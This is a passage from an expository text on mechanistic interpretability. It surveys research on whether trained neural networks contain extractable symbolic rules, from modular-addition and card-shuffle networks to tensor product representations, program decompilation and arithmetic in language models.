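On this circle, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 still score 0.62. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise could change the answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where each number is several steps further round, and adds up the scores. Two circles already help a good deal for 3 + 6:

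| Candidate | Steps of 51.4° | Steps of 102.9° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The main network used five circles. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in its weights, then tested their explanation by replacing or deleting parts of the network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing their activity with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3%. Deleting the ten directions of activity that carry the five circles made the network worse than guessing. Keeping only the five circles in the outputs lowered the loss by 70%, so the simplified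 version did the task slightly better than the original network.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circles from the start of training and found that they began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network succeeded on unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

The formula fitted the other 79 hidden units less well, and the predicted scores didn't account for about 5% of the variation in the outputs. It was also unclear how ReLUs multiply sines by cosines, which Chun Hei Yip and colleagues later explained as a kind of numerical integration.

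A much simpler rule, "add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more", describes the network's answers just as well, but it misdescribes the steps that produce them. The real steps involve cosines, so anyone who requires a rule to consist of discrete symbols can say that this network contains none. But a person can write the steps down, work an example by hand and predict which deletions will ruin the network. The conclusion of the absence argument, that whatever an extraction method produces comes from the method, is therefore false here.

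Other networks do modular addition somewhat differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a distinction that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues drew between "clock" networks, which add angles as above, and "pizza" networks, which add the two points themselves. For 3 and 6, adding the points gives (−0.28, −0.35), at 231.4 degrees, which is half of the combined angle of 462.9 degrees. But 1 + 1 also equals 2, and adding its points gives a direction of 51.4 degrees, exactly opposite. A pizza network's later stages must therefore produce the same answer for opposite directions.

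Which kind of network emerges depends on the training settings, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. The trigonometric method also appears outside transformers that read numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures and had to draw their sum.

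### Two algorithms for the same networks

Combining shuffles is a harder task of the same kind. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Modular addition is also a group, but order matters when combining shuffles and doesn't when adding numbers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine shuffles, and proposed that the networks use a general version of the trigonometric method. Each shuffle has a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network combines shuffles a and b by multiplying their matrices. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying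 the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the numbers on the product's diagonal. The sum is highest when c is the right answer.

A group has several basic sets of matrices, and a network can use any that suit the task. Of the 128 hidden units in the main network, 119 used one set of four-by-four matrices, and seven used a set of single numbers that record only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The remaining two units were always off. Together, the two sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Deleting the product of the four-by-four matrices from the hidden activity ruined the network's performance, while deleting the separate matrices for a and b made no difference.

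Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks of the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Apart from the odd-or-even numbers, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. In their account, most hidden units respond to where particular cards go.

One unit detects whether two shuffles together move the first card to fifth place. The earlier shuffle moves the first card to some place m, and the later shuffle moves the card in some place n to fifth place, so the first card ends up fifth exactly when m equals n. The unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the earlier shuffle, depending on m. It receives the negative of the value for n from the later shuffle, so the two inputs sum to 0 exactly when m equals n. A ReLU also outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. There are 25 questions of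 this type, one for each card and place, and their answers identify a shuffle completely.

The set of all shuffles that move the first card to fifth place is an example of a coset. Across 128 networks for five cards and 100 networks for six, more than 99% of the hidden units responded at least somewhat uniformly to all the shuffles in a coset, and most did so almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues then changed the five-card networks in ways that should matter if the numbers have to cancel:

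| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the signs of one shuffle's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Exchange the numbers for the two shuffles | 1% |
| Replace each ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

Reversing both signs leaves the cancellation intact. The absolute value makes a unit respond to every nonzero sum, so it should work better than a ReLU, and the loss did fall when it replaced the ReLU. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the matrix-based account doesn't predict this.

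The two accounts are hard to distinguish by the network's output scores. For the four-by-four matrices, the sum of the diagonal equals the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The sum is 4 for the right answer, 2 for a shuffle that agrees with it on three cards, and −1 for one that agrees on none. Multiplying matrices and counting cards therefore give every candidate the same score. Stander and colleagues made a similar point about much of the other evidence for matrices.

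### An explanation as a proof

Two groups of competent researchers examined similar networks and reported different algorithms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the hidden units but had missed how the units work together. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence for the arbitrariness argument than it first appears.

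The four-by-four matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another, as the shuffles move five cards. (For four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions.) In the networks that Wu and colleagues understood, each hidden unit works with a pair of these points, and the units together cover all 25 pairs. These networks contain the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues noticed. Because the matrices only rearrange five points, a unit's response depends on where cards go, as Stander and colleagues noticed.

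This also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned this set of matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The other set moves at least ten points, so covering every pair takes at least 100 units instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to turn it into a proof about each network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its next-highest score. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever this margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must give the right answer. A good explanation should make the proof quicker than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and should guarantee an accuracy close to the true one.

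They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. They found that many of the networks where it failed lacked some of the 25 pairs or combined them inconsistently. They also tried to build a proof from the coset account, but it guaranteed nothing for any network.

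That last result doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their more serious criticism is that when they repeated Stander and colleagues' changes on a network that the coset account couldn't fit, the results went in the same direction. Although those tests could have exposed a wrong explanation, passing them supported the coset account less than it seemed to.

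The proof partly answers the arbitrariness argument. It does not depend on which description an observer finds natural, because a false account of the weights produces a poor guarantee. However, two different accounts could still produce equally good guarantees. An explanation also failed for about half of a batch of networks with the same design, training and task. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that 50 training runs settled on different sets of matrices, so an algorithm recovered from one network may not describe another.

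Theorists have since turned to how training produces these solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) asks whether a network that learns to combine the elements of any finite group will discover that group's basic matrices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem which of these matrices a network will learn, and with what probability. It also notes that mathematicians can prove that the algorithm gives the right answers, but only experiments can show that a trained network uses it.

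### Replacing a network's codes with symbolic structures

Smolensky's own group has looked for symbols inside trained networks. In 1990 he described tensor product representations, which store a structure as a list of numbers. Each item in the structure (a "filler") and each position (a "role") has its own list of numbers. To get the list for the whole structure, one multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results.

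For example, let A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and let the first place have the list (1, 1) and the second place (1, −1). The code for CA is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2), and the code for AC is (4, −2). Each number in a code depends on both letters, but half the sum of the two numbers gives the first letter's value, and half their difference gives the second's. A network with such codes can distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", which Fodor and Pylyshyn said a set of active features alone can't do.

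To look for such codes in a trained network, researchers first guess which roles it uses. They then fit an equation to the network's own codes:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

In this equation, f is the list of numbers for a filler, r is the list for a role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. Finally, the researchers feed the codes the equation produces into the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information the network needs.

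In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tried this on recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of digits. For networks that read from left to right, the equation worked on over 99% of sequences when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, but on only 11% when position was counted only from the right. No set of roles worked well for networks that read in both directions. In four networks that encoded ordinary sentences, ignoring word order worked almost as well as any structured set of roles.

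In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos and colleagues (2019) used a second network to learn the roles. They found symbolic structure in a network trained on SCAN, a task that requires turning simple commands into sequences of actions, but again found little sign of it in the sentence encoders.

The results for language models are much better. McCoy and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20b, a model that OpenAI released for download, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the code for every word or symbol of the input, except in fixed parts of the prompt, at all 25 layers. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. This required roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object",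 and codes that also stored the preceding words.

They also edited single parts of a code. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. Subtracting the equation's code for the 3 and adding its code for an 8 in the same position should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

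A table with a separate entry for each word in each position might also pass these tests. McCoy and colleagues therefore left certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject, out of the fitting and tested the equation on them. For every task in GPT-OSS except arithmetic, the equation did substantially better than would be possible if the model stored every combination separately.

The method recovers how the model stores its inputs but not the rules that operate on them. It doesn't explain how the model builds its codes, or how it gets from the code for 7 + −6 × 3 to the answer −11. The researchers had to supply the roles, and they tested narrow types of problem whose structure they already knew.

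### What this does to Smolensky's 1988 thesis

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, see these results as support for Smolensky's position between eliminativism and implementationalism. They argue that the models have only approximately symbolic structure, because the edits succeeded about 90% of the time. That evidence is ambiguous, because an edit could also fail if the model's symbols were exact but the fitted equation was slightly wrong.

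McCoy and colleagues' other evidence is better. A language model's code for the full stop at the end of a sentence contains information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from these codes. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right using codes from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% using codes produced by the equation, even though it had never trained on the equation's codes. They conclude that the model's own codes are a noisy version of an exact structure, as one would expect from Smolensky's view.

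The results support his claim that concepts are patterns over many units, since every edit changes all the numbers in a code. They fit less well with his doubts about precise descriptions at the conceptual level. An equation whose terms are "subject", "verb" and particular words is such a description, and it came within a few points of the model's own accuracy. In his coffee example, the pattern for coffee varied with its surroundings, whereas the equation gives a word the same list of numbers in every role and still predicts combinations it wasn't fitted to. At least on these tasks, a language model's codes are closer to ordinary symbols than the example suggested. These results don't settle whether its processing is equally close, and (8c) was about processing too.

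In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky and colleagues designed a language for writing symbolic programs as sets of if-then rules, and a procedure that turns any such program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network carries out the program exactly, but like other networks built to follow given rules, it doesn't show that training produces such rules.

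### From trained networks to computer code

The most ambitious form of rule extraction turns trained weights into a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method maps a network's hidden states to whole numbers, which turns the network into a finite automaton. It then searches for a formula that reproduces the automaton's transitions and writes that formula as Python code. For a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, the formula would be "new state = old state XOR input", where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two is 1.

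The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't, without any human code to learn from. GPT-4, which wrote programs without looking at any network, solved 30. Current models would presumably do far better than GPT-4, so the comparison matters less now. The benchmark also includes networks that had learned the other 30 tasks, but the method recovered no correct program from them.

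Transformers need a different approach because they have no single state to map. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to translate a transformer built like GPT-2 into a program with exactly the same outputs, under a simplifying assumption about the step that rescales activations between layers. The program is written in a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

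The program is often short, which matters more than the translation being exact. An exact translation alone doesn't reveal much, just as rewriting a ReLU network as a decision tree doesn't make it readable. The networks were small and had learned algorithmic tasks and formal languages, for which short programs were known to be possible. Earlier work had established that transformers could run such programs, but not that trained transformers do so in a form people can read.

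### Arithmetic and abstract rules in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and the results are messier. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several language models to a small set of hidden units in the later layers. Each unit responds to a simple pattern, such as the first number or the result lying in a certain range, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. No single unit is reliable, but their combined effect produces the right answer in most cases. When they sorted the units into types and disabled those relevant to a particular sum, the model's answers to it got worse. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm.

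In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, only 95 fits, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, so asking a language model for its rules can't replace extracting them.

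Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths by replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation, which misses some of what the model does. They then checked the main steps by changing features in the original model. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The arithmetic results don't fully support either side. A handful of range estimates and digit tables is a set of rules, and observers didn't invent it, because disabling the parts has the expected effects. But nobody has written out the complete set, so the argument that extraction takes too much work still has force. These rules may also explain why researchers could delete the apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B without much effect, since a model that combines an estimate with a last digit doesn't need to carry.

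Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) found something more like a symbolic procedure on a different kind of task. They gave language models sequences of arbitrary words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the models had to complete a new sequence with the same pattern. According to Yang and colleagues, attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) do this in three stages. Heads in early layers label each word with a variable, A or B, according to whether it matches another word. Heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that the variable stands for in the current sequence.

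Yang and colleagues tested these stages by transferring the heads' activity from one prompt to another and by disabling the heads. The middle stage applies the rule to variables, regardless of the particular words, as a symbolic program would. But the patterns are very simple, and the models may handle other kinds of reasoning quite differently.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks in a way that makes extraction easier. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed everything the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit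 from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One of these tasks was to close quoted text in a program with the right kind of quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, two hidden units detect a quotation mark and register whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can follow how the circuit carries out this short rule connection by connection.

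*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this isn't true of dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits.

These successes come from networks designed to be readable, so they are weak evidence of what the same methods would find in a commercial language model. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. If the translation is faithful, a circuit in the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

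### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by what the researchers ended up with.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compact rule or algorithm | Modular addition; about half of Wu and colleagues' shuffle networks; 32 of Michaud and colleagues' 62 tasks; many of the small transformers translated into RASP; quotation marks in sparse transformers; ABA and ABB patterns in language models |
| Many small rules | Arithmetic in ordinary language models |
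| No usable rule | The remaining shuffle networks; Michaud and colleagues' other 30 tasks; about three-quarters of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried |

The tensor-product studies don't fit into this table, because they recovered the structures that rules would operate on and left the rules themselves unknown.

Compact results come mostly from small networks with exact tasks, but an exact task isn't enough. Ordinary addition is as exact as modular addition, yet language models do it with a collection of partial rules. The networks in the last row may still contain rules. Wu and colleagues' account succeeded on some networks for which the coset account had guaranteed nothing, and a later account might succeed on the rest.

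The successes are also unrepresentative. Researchers chose modular addition and card shuffles partly because mathematicians already understood them thoroughly, so they knew what to look for. Stander and colleagues could compare each hidden unit with all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles, and still called the work "quite challenging". Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might be doing when it summarises a contract.
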